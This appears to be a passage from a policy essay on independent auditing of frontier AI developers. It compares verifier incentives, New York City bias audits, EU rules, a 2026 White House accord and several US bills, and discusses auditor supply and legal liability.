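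The threat of losing a licence deters a verifier from writing lenient reports only if the government is likely enough to catch them. Suppose a verifier has three clients, each worth $50 million to it over the coming years. A strict report that carries a 30% chance of losing the client has an expected cost of $15 million. A lenient report risks the licence and therefore all three clients, worth $150 million. The lenient report costs less unless the government has more than a 10% chance of catching it and revoking the licence. If the government waits for a catastrophe to expose the lenient report, the chance is probably far lower, because a developer with poor safeguards can go for years without a disaster.

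Random assignment would remove the $15 million cost, since a developer couldn't switch to another verifier. Scholl thinks it would also destroy the competition that is supposed to improve the methods. It would end competition for clients, but verifiers could compete for the regulator's approval instead. The regulator could recheck a share of the reports and assign more work to the verifiers whose findings held up. To do this, it would need enough expertise to judge the verifiers' work, and licensing was meant to reduce the need for that expertise.

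### Audits that the law already requires

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated tools in hiring or promotion to get an independent bias audit each year and publish a summary. This technology audit mainly compares selection rates between groups. The employer chooses and pays the auditor. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had students check 391 employers, and the students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about the tools.

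The other 373 employers had not necessarily broken the law, which covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement. Employers decide whether their tools do, so an outsider can't tell an employer that ignored the law from one that had nothing to audit. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases.

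Leading AI developers would find it harder to avoid notice, because they are few and well known. But the lesson about enforcement still applies to them. The city's fines are at most $1,500 per violation, and someone has to check that audits took place.

The EU's Digital Services Act is a closer comparison because it covers large technology companies that, like LLM developers, have secrets to protect. It requires yearly audits of online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the European Commission designated the first 19 in April 2023. The platform pays, but the auditor can't accept a fee that depends on the result or audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. The auditor also can't have sold the platform related services in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to for 12 months afterwards. If the auditor's opinion is not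 positive, the platform has a month to set out how it will act on the recommendations or explain why it won't follow them.

These rules would deal with several of the conflicts of interest in AI auditing, and lawmakers could copy them almost word for word. They wouldn't make vague duties clearer. Raji and colleagues warned in 2022, when the Act was still a proposal, that it gave auditors little guidance on translating broad terms into specific expectations. They advise auditors to replace "Is there bias?" with a question such as whether an advertising system breaks a named provision of housing law. Few questions about a language model's risk of catastrophe can be based on such a precise legal provision.

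### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord. It describes four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended".
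4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports of both and makes sure the company acts on them.

The third layer is mainly a process audit of operating effectiveness. An auditor could satisfy the wording without testing a model, but a good auditor would probably test the monitors.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force, as the National Law Review explains. It sets no qualifications for auditors, no rules on their independence or methods, and no duty to publish their reports. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a giant loophole and asks who will audit the auditors. She runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, so she would gain from stricter rules.

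On 3 December the White House announced deadlines for the companies. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also aim to have a board committee review their compliance by the January date. The new description of the auditor's job is looser than the accord's and might cover a technology audit. Auditors may start a month before there are agreed standards to audit against, so they could usefully begin by criticising the drafts.

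### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American proposal is the *FRONTIER Act*, which Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026. It would require two kinds of external audit.

The first is a yearly process audit for any developer of frontier models with revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years. The auditor would report whether the company had substantially complied with its own safety framework, and would have a right of access to the records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for the work. The company could require the auditor to work on its premises and restrict note-taking. The company could pay the auditor, but payment could not depend on the result, and neither the company nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other.

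The second applies to developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over the same period. They would have to retain a licensed verifier to assess whether their framework and safeguards are adequate, including for models they use only internally. At least every six months, the verifier would send its report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company couldn't edit the government's version. The company could redact the public version on listed grounds if it gave reasons. A verifier that found an imminent risk of catastrophe would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could order the company to stop using the model.

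The July text of the bill defines the assessment in terms of the company's framework, governance, monitoring and mitigation, so a verifier could probably do it mostly as a process audit. Verifiers could also test models, because they get access to systems and must propose benchmarks and methods when they apply for a licence. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece about an earlier draft, described the assessment as a "crash test of the products themselves", which doesn't quite fit the July text.

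The test of adequacy is also unusual in that mitigation is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer could therefore justify a larger risk by promising larger benefits, and an auditor has no established way to measure the benefits or the risk.

The bill answers part of Scholl's objection. Developers can't opt out of verification. A verifier must lose its licence if the models it verified turn out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless it had identified the weakness, recommended an adequate remedy and been ignored. This gives verifiers a strong reason to put problems in writing. It may also lead them to list every weakness they can think of, which would make the important ones harder to find.

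The government could also order an extra assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings, like the rechecks in the Gujarat trial. But the developer would still choose and pay its verifier, and the bill would not stop it from switching to another after a critical report. The bill would also charge large developers fees to cover the cost of a government register. Congress could collect verification fees the same way and let the regulator assign the verifiers.

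OpenAI supports the requirement for independent audits but has not endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. One controversial clause would have stopped states from imposing new duties related to catastrophic risk, including audits. In November Trahan published an outline of a revision that would let stronger state laws stand, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill.

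### Rival bills and existing laws

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised FRONTIER Act with two newer proposals. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and would also rely on independent verifiers. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal or external use. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. None of the three is law, and any bill that hasn't passed before this Congress ends in early January will have to start again.

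| Measure | Position in early December 2026 | Kind of audit | External auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary | Mainly process | Yes, chosen by the company |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Bill, under revision | Process, with room for tests of models | Yes, licensed for the largest developers |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Mainly technology, before release | Yes, independent verifiers |
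| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Mainly technology, before internal or external use | Yes, government staff |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Neither | Not required |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect in January 2027 | Neither | Not required |
| EU AI Act | In force, with a voluntary code of practice | Technology | Not required by the Act, but usually expected under the code |

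California's law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. A developer that uses third parties very little can comply by accurately saying so. New York's legislators removed a requirement for yearly outside audits before they passed the RAISE Act. Both laws would still help auditors because they require companies to put commitments in writing.

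The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, but lets the developers do this themselves. Companies can sign a code of practice to show that they comply, and signatories commit to using independent external evaluators unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or they have searched and can't find anyone qualified. The second exception could become important if demand for auditors grows faster than supply. The Act also lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If the Commission uses that power, the Act is the strongest of the existing laws.

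### Enough qualified people

Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI involves six researchers for four months, or two person-years of work, on four claims about one kind of risk. If all six signatories of the accord had an assessment of that size twice a year, the work would occupy 24 full-time researchers. Covering all four categories of risk that Brundage and colleagues list would take nearly 100, not counting the work of reviewing documents such as safety committee minutes.

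Those numbers are small compared with the accounting profession's, but qualified people are hard to find. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that anyone with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies during their career. A strict ban on past ties could therefore exclude most competent candidates. It would be more practical to publish the ties, as METR does, and to keep anyone who owns shares in a company or has a close relationship with it off the team that audits it.

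Developers also waste some of the existing evaluation capacity. Outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release, according to Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, so they have to keep staff free or drop other work.

METR refuses payment, which removes an obvious source of pressure, but it would be difficult for the whole field to do the same. Donors would have to fund a service that some of the world's richest companies need, and they could stop at any time. Letting developers pay auditors directly would bring in more money and more auditors, but also the incentives that Raji and colleagues describe. A compulsory levy, paid into a pool that developers don't control, is probably the best of these options. The FRONTIER Act would at least commission a yearly report to Congress on how many licensed verifiers there are, whether they can meet demand and how independent they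 remain.

### Lawsuits against auditors

Auditors who work without a company's consent face legal threats. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist order to New York University researchers who were studying its advertising system, and Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch with legal action. A cooperative auditor has the company's permission but faces other legal risks. The company could sue over a breach of confidentiality, or victims of a disaster could sue the auditor for failing to foresee it.

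The July text of the FRONTIER Act would give licensed verifiers broad protection from lawsuits. Nobody could sue a verifier for losses from a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except for death or serious physical injury that the verifier caused by wilful misconduct. The victim would need clear and convincing evidence of that misconduct, and a verifier that had met its legal obligations could not be found to have committed it. If a verifier carelessly approved a model that caused a $10 billion cyberattack in which nobody was injured, the victims could recover nothing from the verifier.

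Auditors need some protection from liability, because one catastrophe could bankrupt any of them and few firms would accept that risk. But lawsuits are one of the few penalties a lenient auditor could face, and this clause removes them almost entirely. Capping damages at some multiple of the audit fee would keep the risk affordable while still penalizing careless work.

The immunity doesn't cover the auditors who would carry out the yearly compliance audits, or lawsuits by the developer over a critical report. Employees who help auditors would also have little protection. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, complained in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. Members of the public, presumably including employees, could confidentially report safety incidents to the government,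 but managers hiding records from the auditor wouldn't count as a safety incident.
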